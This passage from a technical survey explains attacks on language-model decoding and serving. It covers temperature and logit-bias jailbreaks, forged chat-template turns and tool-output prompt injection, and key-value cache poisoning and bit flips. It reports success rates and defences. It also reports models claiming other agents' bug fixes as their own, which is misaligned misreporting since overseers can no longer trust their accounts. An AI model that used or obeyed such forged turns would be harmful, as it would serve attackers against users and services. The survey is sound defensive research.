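The earlier invented model opens its replies to harmful requests with a refusal 99% of the time. If the opening is simplified to one choice between two tokens, the odds at a temperature of 1 are 99 to 1 in favour of refusing. At a temperature of 2, they fall to the square root of 99, or about 10 to 1, and the model avoids the refusal opening 9% of the time instead of 1%. At a temperature near zero, it always refuses. A bias has a more direct effect. Adding 5 to the score of the non-refusing token at a temperature of 1 multiplies its odds by $e^5 \approx 148$, and the model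 then chooses it 60% of the time.

A large enough logit bias can practically force a token, but it normally applies at every step, so the model may keep repeating that token. Blocking the usual first words of a refusal avoids this problem, though the model may still refuse with different words.

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang et al., 2023) drew attention to sampling settings by changing them, rather than the user's request, to attack open models. Many safety tests at the time used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Such a test can miss harmful replies that are less likely than a refusal.

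Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, turn this gap into a formal question. Given a model $M$, a prompt $p$ and a decoding method $D$, is there a reply $\hat{r}$ that a judge would call harmful and for which

$$\Pr_D[\hat{r} \mid M, p] \ge \epsilon \cdot \mathcal{L}_n$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the expected probability of the first $n$ tokens of a sampled reply, where $n$ is the length of $\hat{r}$, and the tester chooses $\epsilon$. The threshold has to depend on length because every long reply is extremely improbable. Checking all replies is impossible, since even ten choices of token at each step allow $10^{20}$ replies of 20 tokens. Lin and colleagues' program first samples some ordinary replies and then searches less likely paths, giving low priority to those that look like refusals. They conclude that seemingly minor changes to the decoding settings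 can greatly alter how vulnerable a model appears. But finding a harmful reply in this way only proves that it is possible, and an ordinary user who sends the same prompt might need many attempts to see it.

Temperature makes less difference when an attack already works well. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) tested jailbreaks at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found that success rates rose with temperature on most models. It describes Qwen2.5-32B as particularly sensitive, but the success rate on that model rose only from 87.4% to 90.1%. A high temperature probably helps an attacker more when the model usually refuses and the attacker can try many times.

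Several newer Claude models no longer let clients set the temperature, and Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still change its temperature.

### Removing or imitating the chat template

The remaining route uses the markers that separate speakers' turns. In *ChatBug*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that developers train models to follow a chat template but users don't have to. They tested eight models on all 520 AdvBench requests. In their message overflow attack, the attacker's text continues past the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the text after the marker becomes an assistant prefix. In their format mismatch attack, the attacker omits the template's markers or replaces them with another model's.

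The table gives the share of replies (%) that Llama Guard 2 classified as harmful. ChatML is the template that OpenAI developed.

| Input | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal template | 3.7 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No markers | 40.4 | 55.6 | 12.7 | 50.0 |
| ChatML markers | 37.9 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Normal template and a fixed prefix | 89.4 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 84.2 |

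Removing the chat markers made Llama-3 comply with half the requests, even with no prefilled reply. Its refusals therefore seem to depend partly on the input looking like a chat. They did not depend on the exact markers, because it still refused almost everything with ChatML's markers. A fixed prefix was more effective than either change on all four models.

Describing these attacks as a user ignoring the template understates the access they need. Jiang and colleagues used the API's prefill feature for Claude and, for GPT-3.5, a Microsoft Azure service that let them write the whole input, including the markers. Their results therefore do not show that someone typing into a chat window could do the same.

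Jiang and colleagues protected Vicuna by training it on examples of the attacks. After 20 rounds of training, at most 6.4% of replies were harmful under any of the attacks they tested, but the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 6.28 to 6.02.

### Forged turns in the conversation

Someone who can type only into a chat window might still try to forge a turn. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published in an IEEE journal in 2026) describes how this could work. The user's message contains the markers that end the user's turn and start the assistant's, then an invented reply, then the markers that return the turn to the user. If the service passes the markers through unchanged, the model receives what looks like a longer conversation. An API client doesn't need to insert markers because it can put the invented reply in an assistant message.

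A turn forged in this way can't be left open like a prefill, because the service adds its own markers after the user's text and the model always starts a new reply. Meng and colleagues' first attack therefore puts an agreeing opening in the forged turn and asks the model to continue it. Their second attack has the model do a harmless-looking word exercise before it gives the harmful answer. They had found that a harmful opening became more likely when 100 words of harmless text came before it, which fits the evidence that safety training acts mainly on a reply's first tokens.

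The table shows single-attempt success rates (%) on AdvBench for five of the ten models, as judged by Llama Guard 2.

| Model | Forged opening and a request to continue | Harmful answer deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 52.8 |

With ten attempts per request and a reworded prompt each time, the better attack reached 89% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on GPT-4o.

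Meng and colleagues suggest that the developers of Llama-3.1 may have fixed the weakness that prefilling exploits. This is unlikely, because Dotsinski and Eustratiadis later found that a single agreeing prefix worked for 77.1% of AdvBench requests on the same model. More plausibly, asking a model to continue a finished turn is a much weaker attack than leaving its turn open. The forged conversation also included much other material, such as a new system prompt telling the model never to refuse, which may have made Llama-3.1 more likely to refuse. On Llama-3-8B, by contrast, removing that system prompt cut the success rate from 57.1% to 1.0%.

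The experiments used APIs for all ten models, so they give little evidence of how often a forged turn would succeed in a commercial chat window. They show why blocking prefills doesn't fully protect a service. A service can ignore a final assistant message, as OpenAI's endpoints do, but Meng and colleagues' attacks place the forged replies earlier and end with a user message.

### Forged turns in tool output

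An AI agent uses tools to read web pages, emails and other material that strangers may have written. Developers train agents to give system messages the most authority, user messages less, and tool output the least. Forged markers can make tool output look like a message from the user or the system. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested whether these markers make instructions hidden in tool output more effective.

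Chang and colleagues tested nine models on the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task. They hid either a bare instruction or an invented seven-turn conversation in which the assistant came to agree to that instruction. The table gives the average success rates (%) for the six open-weight models.

| Hidden text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
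|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain text | 15.1 | 5.2 |
| Instruction with forged markers | 45.9 | 32.1 |
| Conversation in plain text | 7.7 | 20.0 |
| Conversation with forged markers | 52.3 | 39.0 |

The two conversation rows are the most informative because they use the same words and differ only in how the speakers are labelled. On InjecAgent, the markers made the conversation almost seven times as effective. The effect varied widely between models. Adding the markers to a bare instruction on InjecAgent raised the success rate from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2, whose template has no strong markers for each speaker.

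The researchers also added forged reasoning in which the model agreed to the instruction. This raised GLM-4.5's rate on InjecAgent to 69.3% but made little difference to Qwen3's. The effect of the reasoning that Brůna and colleagues planted also depended on the model.

### What filtering the markers can stop

A template's markers are usually special tokens, each with its own entry in the model's vocabulary. When a user types a marker, the service's software can convert it into the special token or into a string of ordinary characters. If it produces the special token, the forged marker is identical to a real one in the model's input. Services can prevent this by removing markers from untrusted text or always treating them as ordinary characters.

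This does not stop forged messages sent through an API. The attacker's text contains no markers, because the service adds genuine ones around whatever the client puts in the assistant field.

It may also fail against text that only resembles a marker. Jiang and colleagues found that the tokenizers of all four of their open models split ChatML's markers into ordinary tokens, yet the markers affected how often the models complied. Vicuna and Llama-2 split them identically, but Vicuna gave harmful replies to 37.9% of requests and Llama-2 to 3.3%. The vocabulary therefore can't explain the difference, which must come from what each model has learned.

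Chang and colleagues found a similar effect in closed models, whose templates are secret. On AgentDojo, hidden instructions formatted with the template of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS worked on GPT-4o 40.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% in plain text. Some models were much more sensitive to the choice of template. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed 57.2% of instructions in its own template and at most 0.3% in any other.

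Chang and colleagues tested whether filtering out exact markers would be enough by changing 10% of the template's characters at random. The altered versions still did better than plain text on all three models they tried. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because some markers would have survived the changes and a real filter would remove those. If each character has a one in ten chance of changing, a 12-character marker stays intact 28% of the time. Still, blocking a list of exact strings is unlikely to stop an attacker who can test variations.

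Reminding the agent of the user's request, or marking where tool output begins and ends, still left forged turns at least as successful as plain-text attacks on an undefended agent. Separate detectors worked better, but they deleted the whole tool output whenever they flagged something, so the agent often couldn't finish the user's task.

ChatInject is ordinary prompt injection, in which a third party hides an instruction in material that the agent reads on the user's behalf. The forged markers make the instruction more convincing, but the attacker still relies on the agent to obey it and writes none of the agent's actual reply. Dialogue Injection uses the same kind of forgery for a jailbreak, with the user as the attacker. Whether either counts as an attack on decoder state depends on how broadly one defines the term.

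## Tampering with the key-value cache

An attacker can change the key-value cache without leaving any text that a filter or a person could read, unlike with a prefix, a forced schema value or a forged turn. The change also breaks the match between cache and tokens that the equivalence principle depends on.

Attackers can reach the cache in several ways. Someone who controls the server's memory can edit it directly. If a service reuses cached text across customers, an ordinary customer may be able to plant text whose stored keys and values are later used for another customer's request. If a service keeps the cache of an answer but discards the reasoning that preceded it, that reasoning can still influence later answers.

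### What a changed key or value does

Suppose one attention calculation reads from two earlier tokens, "Paris" and "Rome". The score of each token is $s_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$, and here it is 2.2 for Paris and 0 for Rome. The softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$w_{\text{Paris}} = \frac{e^{2.2}}{e^{2.2} + e^{0}} \approx 0.9, \qquad w_{\text{Rome}} \approx 0.1$$

For simplicity, suppose the values are single numbers, 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, so a positive result pushes the model towards Paris. The result is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$.

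If an attacker edits Rome's key so that its score rises from 0 to 4.4, the two weights swap. Rome's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the result becomes −0.8 even though neither value has changed. If the attacker instead leaves the keys alone and changes Rome's value from −1 to −20, the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and the result is $0.9 - 2 = -1.1$.

Adding $\delta$ to a key multiplies that token's odds of attention by $e^{q \cdot \delta / \sqrt{d}}$, and adding $\Delta v$ to a value adds $w_i \Delta v$ to the attention output, where $w_i$ is the token's attention weight. Editing keys only redistributes attention, so the output stays within the range of the stored values. Editing a value can move the output outside that range, but a token that gets a tenth of the attention passes on only a tenth of the change. The effect of a key edit also depends on the query, so it can be large for one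 later token and negligible for the next. A real model repeats this calculation across many heads and layers, and later layers can amplify or offset the change.

### Overwriting the cache directly

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, damaged cached keys in GPT-2 Medium, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, usually in one middle layer. They added random noise, set keys to zero, or rotated them, which changes a key's direction but not its length. Zeroing a key sets the token's score to 0 but doesn't delete the token. In the example above, zeroing Paris's key would give both cities equal weight.

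The damage depended heavily on the task. Accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by over 23%. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage, the F1 score fell from 77.4 to 7.2. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer. Zeroing keys in Llama-2 also lowered its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, by 43%. Low perplexity normally suggests a better model, but the researchers attribute this drop to overconfidence. An operator who monitored only the model's confidence might not notice the damage.

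The paper also gives a worst-case bound. If an edit to a key has length at most $\varepsilon$, the token's attention score can change by at most $\lVert q \rVert \varepsilon / \sqrt{d}$, which follows from the definition of the dot product. It states a similar bound for the model's final next-token scores, but the constant in that bound would have to account for everything the later layers do. The measured changes were well below the bound, so it is a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

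Random damage to the cache makes a model worse without steering it toward a particular output. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) tried to steer models by replacing part of the cache with a coherent history on another subject, a method they call History Swapping. While four Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were explaining how to extract espresso, the researchers overwrote the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of the cache with entries from an explanation of a star's life cycle. They also varied the timing of the swap, the length of the reply and whether they overwrote all the layers, the first quarter or the last quarter.

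The topic clearly changed in 64 of the 324 configurations, and in all 64 the swap covered every layer. If each choice of layers made up a third of the configurations, the attack worked in 64 of 108 full swaps (59%) and none of the 216 partial ones.

Replacing more of the cache did not consistently strengthen the effect. In one set of runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, replacing 25% had no visible effect for about 800 tokens, after which the model started writing about stars. Replacing 50% made it repeat "1000" until it ran out of space. With 75% replaced, it wrote about stars at once but still ended with a table of espresso variables, apparently because the plan for the table was stored in the part of the cache that was not replaced. Because the tests used only one pair of subjects, the 59% figure is a poor guide to how often the method would work elsewhere.

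Both studies assume an attacker who can write to the cache, and History Swapping also requires reading it, either in storage or as it moves between pieces of hardware. Someone with that much control of a server could usually force the model's tokens directly, so the main advantage of editing the cache is concealment.

### Flipping a single bit

An attacker may be able to change a server's memory without controlling the server. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Researchers have done this on graphics cards with GDDR6 memory. The attacker needs to run a program on the same card as the victim, which is possible where a cloud provider shares cards between customers.

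The effect depends on which bit flips. Models usually store cached numbers in 16 bits, with one for the sign, several for the exponent (the scale of the number) and the rest for the mantissa (its digits). In the common BF16 format, flipping the top exponent bit can multiply or divide a number by $2^{128}$. If a flip multiplied Rome's value in the example by that much, Paris's value would have a negligible effect on the result.

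In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) flipped single bits in the key-value cache to force a chosen answer. They tested five open-weight models fine-tuned for tasks with four to six possible answers. The attacker doesn't need the fine-tuned weights, only the public model with the same architecture. The attacker runs 100 unrelated questions on that public model, finds the layers that most change the spread of the activations, and selects the cached values that are consistently largest there. The attacker then tests a flip in each of these values at the last token of the prompt. For every answer option, the team found one bit that made the fine-tuned model choose that option at least 97% of the time, whatever the question.

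The paper also reports a physical attack on an NVIDIA A6000 card. A bit flip took 23 to 32 milliseconds and the model took about 226 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt, so there was enough time to hit the cache during the request. The account is not fully consistent. The attack needs the top exponent bit, which the paper calls bit 15, but bit 15 is the sign bit in this format. The only flip the paper documents as repeatable hit a different bit of the same number.

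CacheTrap affects a single request, but a bit flip can affect many if it lands in the cache of a system prompt that all of an application's users share. The inference engine vLLM keeps one copy of such a prompt's cache, in blocks of 16 tokens, and every request with that prompt reads it. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, used software to flip single bits in these blocks in 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B. Flips at 13 of the 16 bit positions almost never made replies incoherent, but they changed 20% to 50% of replies on average. Flips in the top exponent bit produced incoherent replies in 127 of 150 trials. CacheTrap's near-perfect control may therefore depend on tasks where the model only has to name one option.

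Requests with another system prompt received exactly the same replies as before. For those that shared the damaged block, the effect did not fade over the next 100 requests.

A changed reply can still be correct, so Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured how often a flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The table gives their results for flipping the top mantissa bit, which changes a number by between a quarter and a half of its value.

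| Task | Correct answers that changed (%) | Correct answers that became wrong (%) | Share of changes that did harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming (MBPP+) | 13 | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 64 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.53 | 0.31 | 59 |

A program or a chain of reasoning can usually reach the right result by another route, but a trivia answer is only a few words long, so a change is more likely to make it wrong. The scoring counted 59% of the trivia changes as harmful, but it rejected some acceptable wordings, and the researchers' own reading put the figure at 47%. Nearly all the harm was on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong anyway. Changing how requests were batched alone made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong, so the 3.8% for a flip is less dramatic than it looks.

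In one task relevant to safety, the system prompt told the model to decline medical questions. After 11 of 30 bit flips, the model declined at least one question but then made a medical claim anyway. This happened in only 12 of 2,670 cases, and all 12 involved the same two questions. Bit flips at these positions can make a service slightly less reliable for many people, but nothing in the results suggests that an attacker could use them to choose what the model says.

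### Cached text reused in a new context

Ordinary prefix caching is safe from planted text. It reuses stored keys and values only if every token up to that point is identical, so they match what the model would have computed afresh. But a company document benefits from the cache only if exactly the same text comes before it each time.

Newer systems relax this rule with position-independent reuse. They store the keys and values of a chunk of text and use them again wherever the chunk appears. But above the first layer, a token's keys and values also reflect the tokens before it. If $C(c \mid p)$ is the cache of chunk $c$ computed after text $p$, then in general

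$$C(c \mid p) \neq C(c \mid p')$$

even though $c$ is the same in both cases. Engineers had treated this mismatch as a loss of quality, and they repaired it by recomputing 10% to 20% of the reused tokens.

*HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) turned the mismatch into an attack. The attacker picks a text that other users are likely to send, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions, and sends it to the service with a specially designed string in front. The service computes the text's keys and values with that string as context and stores them. When another user's request contains the same text, the service may reuse the stored version, and the model then gives the attacker's answer even though the request contains nothing suspicious. To design the string, the attacker runs Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search method used in the sockpuppetting study, on a local copy of the model.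 The rest of the attack requires only ordinary queries.

The team tested three models of about 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, with 200 questions from each. They report an untargeted success rate, which counts any change in the answer, and a targeted rate, which counts only the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts. In every row but the first, 30% of the context came from the cache.

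| Tokens recomputed | Accuracy with no attack (%) | Untargeted ASR (%) | Targeted ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no reuse) | 73 | – | – |
| None | 58 | 100 | 100 |
| 10%, chosen at random | 63 | 95 | 94 |
| 10%, chosen by EPIC | 66 | 87 | 85 |
| 10%, chosen by CacheBlend | 68 | 92 | 89 |

The targeted rate is the more informative measure because cache reuse lowers accuracy even without an attack, so a specific wrong answer is stronger evidence of control than a changed one. With CacheBlend, the targeted rate was between 80% and 100% for every model and dataset. The optimised string worked 100% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a plain instruction to give the wrong answer and 23.5% for a passage of misinformation.

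Attackers who don't know the target model do worse. Strings designed on Llama-3.1-8B changed the answers of Llama-3.3-70B in 72% to 79% of cases but produced the attacker's chosen answer in only 35% to 38%. The poisoned entry also has to enter the cache before a legitimate one and stay there until someone uses it. Very popular texts are probably in the cache already, and obscure ones may never come up again, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider the attack most practical for moderately shared material. The main experiments assume that the poisoned entry gets into the cache.

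An attacker could first check whether a text is cached by timing the service, because cached text takes less time to process. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used such timing differences to infer system prompts and other users' requests. This breaches privacy without tampering with the cache, but it can help someone plan an attack that does tamper with it. In preliminary tests by the HijackKV team, one timed query was 81.4% accurate at detecting whether a text was cached, although the query itself can also alter the cache.

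An attacker could also target the index that decides which cache entry to fetch. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied cache-related weaknesses in model-serving software in *Cache Me, Catch You*. If two different prompts have the same index key, one request can read the other's blocks without a hardware fault or special prefix.

### Influence from discarded reasoning

Some experimental systems store the key-value caches of earlier answers and retrieve the most relevant ones to help with new questions. A system may keep only the cache entries for the final response and discard those for the reasoning before it. This doesn't remove the reasoning's influence, because the model attended to the reasoning when it computed the response's keys and values.

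*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) presents an attack called R²ECAP that exploits this. Through ordinary chat, the attacker gets the model to produce reasoning that supports a wrong answer, then a normal-looking response that contains the answer. The system discards the reasoning and stores the response's cache. The attack succeeds if the model later gives a user the same wrong answer or, in programming tasks, writes code with the flaw the attacker chose.

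The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on one set of science questions and two sets of programming tasks. When the user's question was identical to the attacker's, the attack succeeded 40% to 79% of the time. To isolate the effect of the discarded reasoning, they compared two caches of the same response, one computed with the reasoning before it and one without. The first was more effective for every model and dataset, and the differences were largest on programming tasks. This is good evidence that discarded reasoning can still affect the model's output through the cache, although the visible response also contributes because it contains the wrong answer.

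Under the same conditions, R²ECAP beat HijackKV in eight of nine comparisons and took about 10 seconds per question, compared with 800 for HijackKV. But HijackKV had a restricted search budget and was tested on tasks its designers had not used, so the results are better evidence about speed than about which attack is stronger at its best.

A more realistic test used related questions and retrieved the three most similar entries from the store. The success rate fell to between 16% and 46%. Even these figures may overstate the risk, because the researchers filled the store offline with poisoned entries and mention no unpoisoned ones. In a separate test, they could usually induce suitable reasoning and responses through a two-step chat within 20 attempts.

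A prompt injection detector flagged only 1% of the stored responses. This is weak evidence that they are hard to detect, since such detectors look for hidden instructions and these responses contain a wrong answer. A fact-checker might catch more of them.

### Models with a running state

State-space models such as Mamba have no key-value cache. They compress everything they have read into a hidden state of fixed size and update it with each token:

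$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ represents the current token, $\bar{A}_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, and $\bar{B}_t$ controls how much of the new token is added to it. If each of $L$ tokens shrinks the old state to at most a fraction $\rho$ of its size, at most $\rho^L$ of it remains. With $\rho = 0.5$, less than 2% remains after six tokens. A transformer could still attend to its cached entries for the earlier text, but a pure state-space model does not store such entries.

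Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether short phrases can erase earlier information in this way. They gave models summaries of scientific papers, then a phrase of the kind used in prompt injection, then unrelated summaries, and finally true-or-false questions about the first summaries. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba-2.8b's average score fell from 0.242 to about 0.09, a 62% drop. Its accuracy fell from about 62% to 55%, so the model was already doing poorly before the drop.

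The comparison with transformers is also not entirely clear. Pythia-2.8b, the transformer closest to Mamba in size and training data, scored close to chance even without an attack. SmolLM3-3B, a stronger transformer, kept an almost perfect score throughout. Jamba, a much larger hybrid that consists mostly of Mamba layers, also kept an almost perfect score, except when the researchers used its internals to optimise the phrase, and then its score collapsed. SmolLM3 and Jamba had both been trained to follow instructions and Mamba-2.8b had not, so training may explain part of the difference.

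This attack puts the harmful phrase in the input, where a filter can find it, and the model processes it normally. The state therefore matches the text, whereas a bit flip creates a mismatch between them. The attacker needs no special access, only a way to get text into the model's input.

### How close the attacks are to practice

None of these studies reports an attack on a live service. Yamamoto and Matsuura describe what a physical attack on a shared system prompt would require. Other researchers have shown how to detect that a prompt is in the cache and how to flip some chosen bits, but nobody has yet placed a bit flip in a long-lived shared block. Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and offered a patch, which the maintainers declined because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

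HijackKV and R²ECAP avoid the hardware problem because their attackers behave like ordinary customers, but both attacks depend on how a service is set up. HijackKV works only with position-independent cache reuse across users, which at least one commercial product, LMCache, supports. R²ECAP needs a shared store of cached answers. Both teams ran their experiments on their own machines.

Ordinary software bugs can also corrupt a cache without an attack. The advisory *vLLM Base Scheduler KV Cache Corruption Vulnerability Analysis* lists one such bug, which affects vLLM without prefix caching.

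### What defences cost

The most direct protection against planted text is to stop sharing caches between users. vLLM's optional cache salt limits sharing to one user or a chosen group. A poisoned entry from outside a group then never reaches its members, and a flipped bit affects only one group. But each group has to compute and store its own copy of the cache. For Qwen3-8B, a block of 16 tokens takes about 2.25 MiB, so a system prompt of 1,600 tokens needs 225 MiB. A hundred isolated groups would need about 22 GiB for the same prompt.

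Integrity checks let requests keep sharing cached blocks. Yamamoto and Matsuura's patch computes a checksum when a block enters the cache and compares it each time a request uses the block. It caught all 120 bit flips in their test with no false alarms, which limits the damage to roughly one batch of requests. They measured no slowdown, but they served one request at a time on a machine where the processor and graphics chip share memory. On an ordinary graphics card, every check would require copying the block to the processor, and many simultaneous requests would multiply that overhead.

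A checksum would not stop HijackKV or R²ECAP, because it only detects changes made after the service stores a block, and in these attacks the block is already poisoned when it enters the cache. Signed reasoning blocks, which some Claude models use, would not help either, because the signatures authenticate what a client sends back, not what the server keeps.

Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits in hardware. According to figures that Al Nahian and colleagues cite, turning it on for an A6000 reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slows machine-learning work by 3% to 10%, and some cloud providers leave it off. Three flips close together can escape detection, but Yamamoto and Matsuura cite a test on an A6000 in which there was one silent error for every 94 detected.

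Hossain and colleagues tried defences that need less computation, such as clearing part of the cache at intervals or averaging attention over time. Their test can't show whether these work, because the corruption was so mild that accuracy was 60% with or without a defence.

Recomputing the reused tokens weakens HijackKV, but it also uses up the time that reuse was supposed to save. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried recomputing the tokens that receive the most attention from the user's question. The targeted success rate was 49.5% with 20% of the tokens recomputed, and still 13% with 80% recomputed, at about three and a half times the overhead. An attacker who expects recomputation can also allow for it when designing the string. Removing cache entries that look unimportant or suspicious was less effective. Two published defences that do this discarded half the cache and still left a success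 rate of 79%.

For R²ECAP, Zhu and colleagues suggest inspecting everything that contributed to a cached answer, including the reasoning that the system is about to discard. This requires checking much more text, and they have not tested it. If these measures are impractical, a service can return to exact prefix matching. This would be somewhat slower, but in the HotpotQA test it would also have restored the 5 to 15 points of accuracy lost to position-independent reuse.

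## Whether models notice that their words were supplied

A language model can't look up who wrote the opening of a reply, but it might be able to infer that the opening isn't its own. For example, a model that nearly always picks indie games over blockbusters would rarely begin a reply by praising blockbusters. If an attacker supplies such an opening, the model might say, when asked, that somebody inserted it (detection). It might also drop the praise and recommend indie games (resistance), and only resistance changes the reply that the attacker receives.

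Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They use "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to tell inserted text from its own earlier output.

### A test with nothing to refuse

Harmful requests are a poor test of detection because a model that breaks off a harmful answer may have noticed the insertion or may have refused the content. Wang and colleagues therefore asked about everyday choices, such as between a ceramic mug and a glass tumbler. They had GPT-5 write the questions, removed duplicates and put each of the remaining 1,527 in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. The model has no reason to refuse these questions, and its consistent answers show what it would have chosen without interference.

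The researchers inserted text in three ways. In direct-answer tampering, they supplied about the first 25 words of the reply and stopped mid-sentence, as in an ordinary prefill attack. In thinking tampering, they supplied the start of a chain of reasoning. For Claude, they put this reasoning in the visible reply after an imitation thinking tag, as in Brůna and colleagues' tests. In past-round tampering, they forged a complete earlier answer and had the user ask for a final choice.

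After each reply, a judge model checked whether the final choice departed from the inserted argument. The researchers then asked the tested model whether it had written all of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

### Detecting an insertion and following it anyway

Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions that argued against its preference, and it never disowned text it had really written. Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a balanced accuracy:

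$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(P(\text{not me} \mid \text{inserted}) + P(\text{me} \mid \text{own})\Big)$$

With 35% of insertions detected and no false alarms, balanced accuracy is $(0.35 + 1)/2 = 67.5\%$. A model that always gives the same answer, whether "me" or "not me", scores 50%. Ordinary accuracy would depend on the mix of cases. If nine in ten transcripts contained an insertion, always answering "not me" would score 90%. But a balanced accuracy of 67.5% can sound better than it is, since the model here missed almost two thirds of the insertions.

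The table shows the percentage of all replies in which Opus 4.5 detected an insertion, and the percentage in which it did only one of the two things.

| Tampering | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Direct answer | 35 | 28 | 12 |
| Past round | 9 | 4 | 28 |

Detection helped least against direct-answer tampering, which is the closest of the three types to an ordinary prefill attack. In most cases where the model detected this tampering, it had already gone along with the opening.

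The question about authorship came after the reply, so an answer of "not me" does not show that the model noticed anything while it was writing. Resistance can make detection easier. When the researchers let Opus 4.5 explain its answers, it cited a contradiction in half of its explanations for past-round detections, for example between the forged answer and the one it had just given.

Across eight models, the correlation between balanced accuracy and the resistance rate was 0.08, so models that were better at detecting insertions were not noticeably better at resisting them. This correlation compares models' overall rates, and detection and resistance can still be related within one model. Opus 4.5 detected 34% of thinking insertions and resisted 49%. If the two were independent, both would occur in about 17% of replies, but the table implies about 23%.

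Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, detected almost no insertions but still resisted some. In all eight, resistance was far more common when the inserted text opposed the model's preference. We would expect this if a model simply drifts back to its usual answer, which it can do without detecting the insertion.

### What gives an insertion away

Style had a large effect on detection for some models. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text but keep its arguments. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The rewording had little effect on resistance. When they rewrote the text in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 disowned it 93% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 33% of the time, while DeepSeek V3 accepted it as its own every time.

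The imitation thinking tag was another strong clue. When Opus 4.5 explained how it had detected supplied thinking, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mostly the visible tag, which it rarely produces for casual questions. Its 34% detection rate may therefore be weak evidence of whether it can recognise reasoning it didn't write.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, avoided this problem by editing the real reasoning of four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5. They altered half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. When warned that someone might have changed the reasoning, they were usually only modestly more accurate than chance, and often the difference was not statistically significant, even after the researchers deleted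 the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's.

The models were also no better at noticing changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. When Napa and colleagues told them that the reasoning contained an irrelevant extra step, the models found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions. They located a paraphrased or missing step less than 10% of the time. This suggests that they were spotting text that looked out of place rather than recognising their own work.

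In longer transcripts, whether a model claims work as its own can depend on whether the work succeeded. Wang and colleagues showed models records of AI agents trying to fix software bugs and asked each model whether it had done the work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. In one case, Gemini claimed a fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful fixes.

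Stray formatting can also lead a model to the right answer for the wrong reason. The testing software had added tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The software's transcript viewer did not show the tags, but the tested models received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing the tags shifted its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

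### Making a model accept a word it did not choose

All these clues are in the text. Unlike an outside reader, a model might also have access to the internal activations it computed before the inserted words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic on several Claude models.

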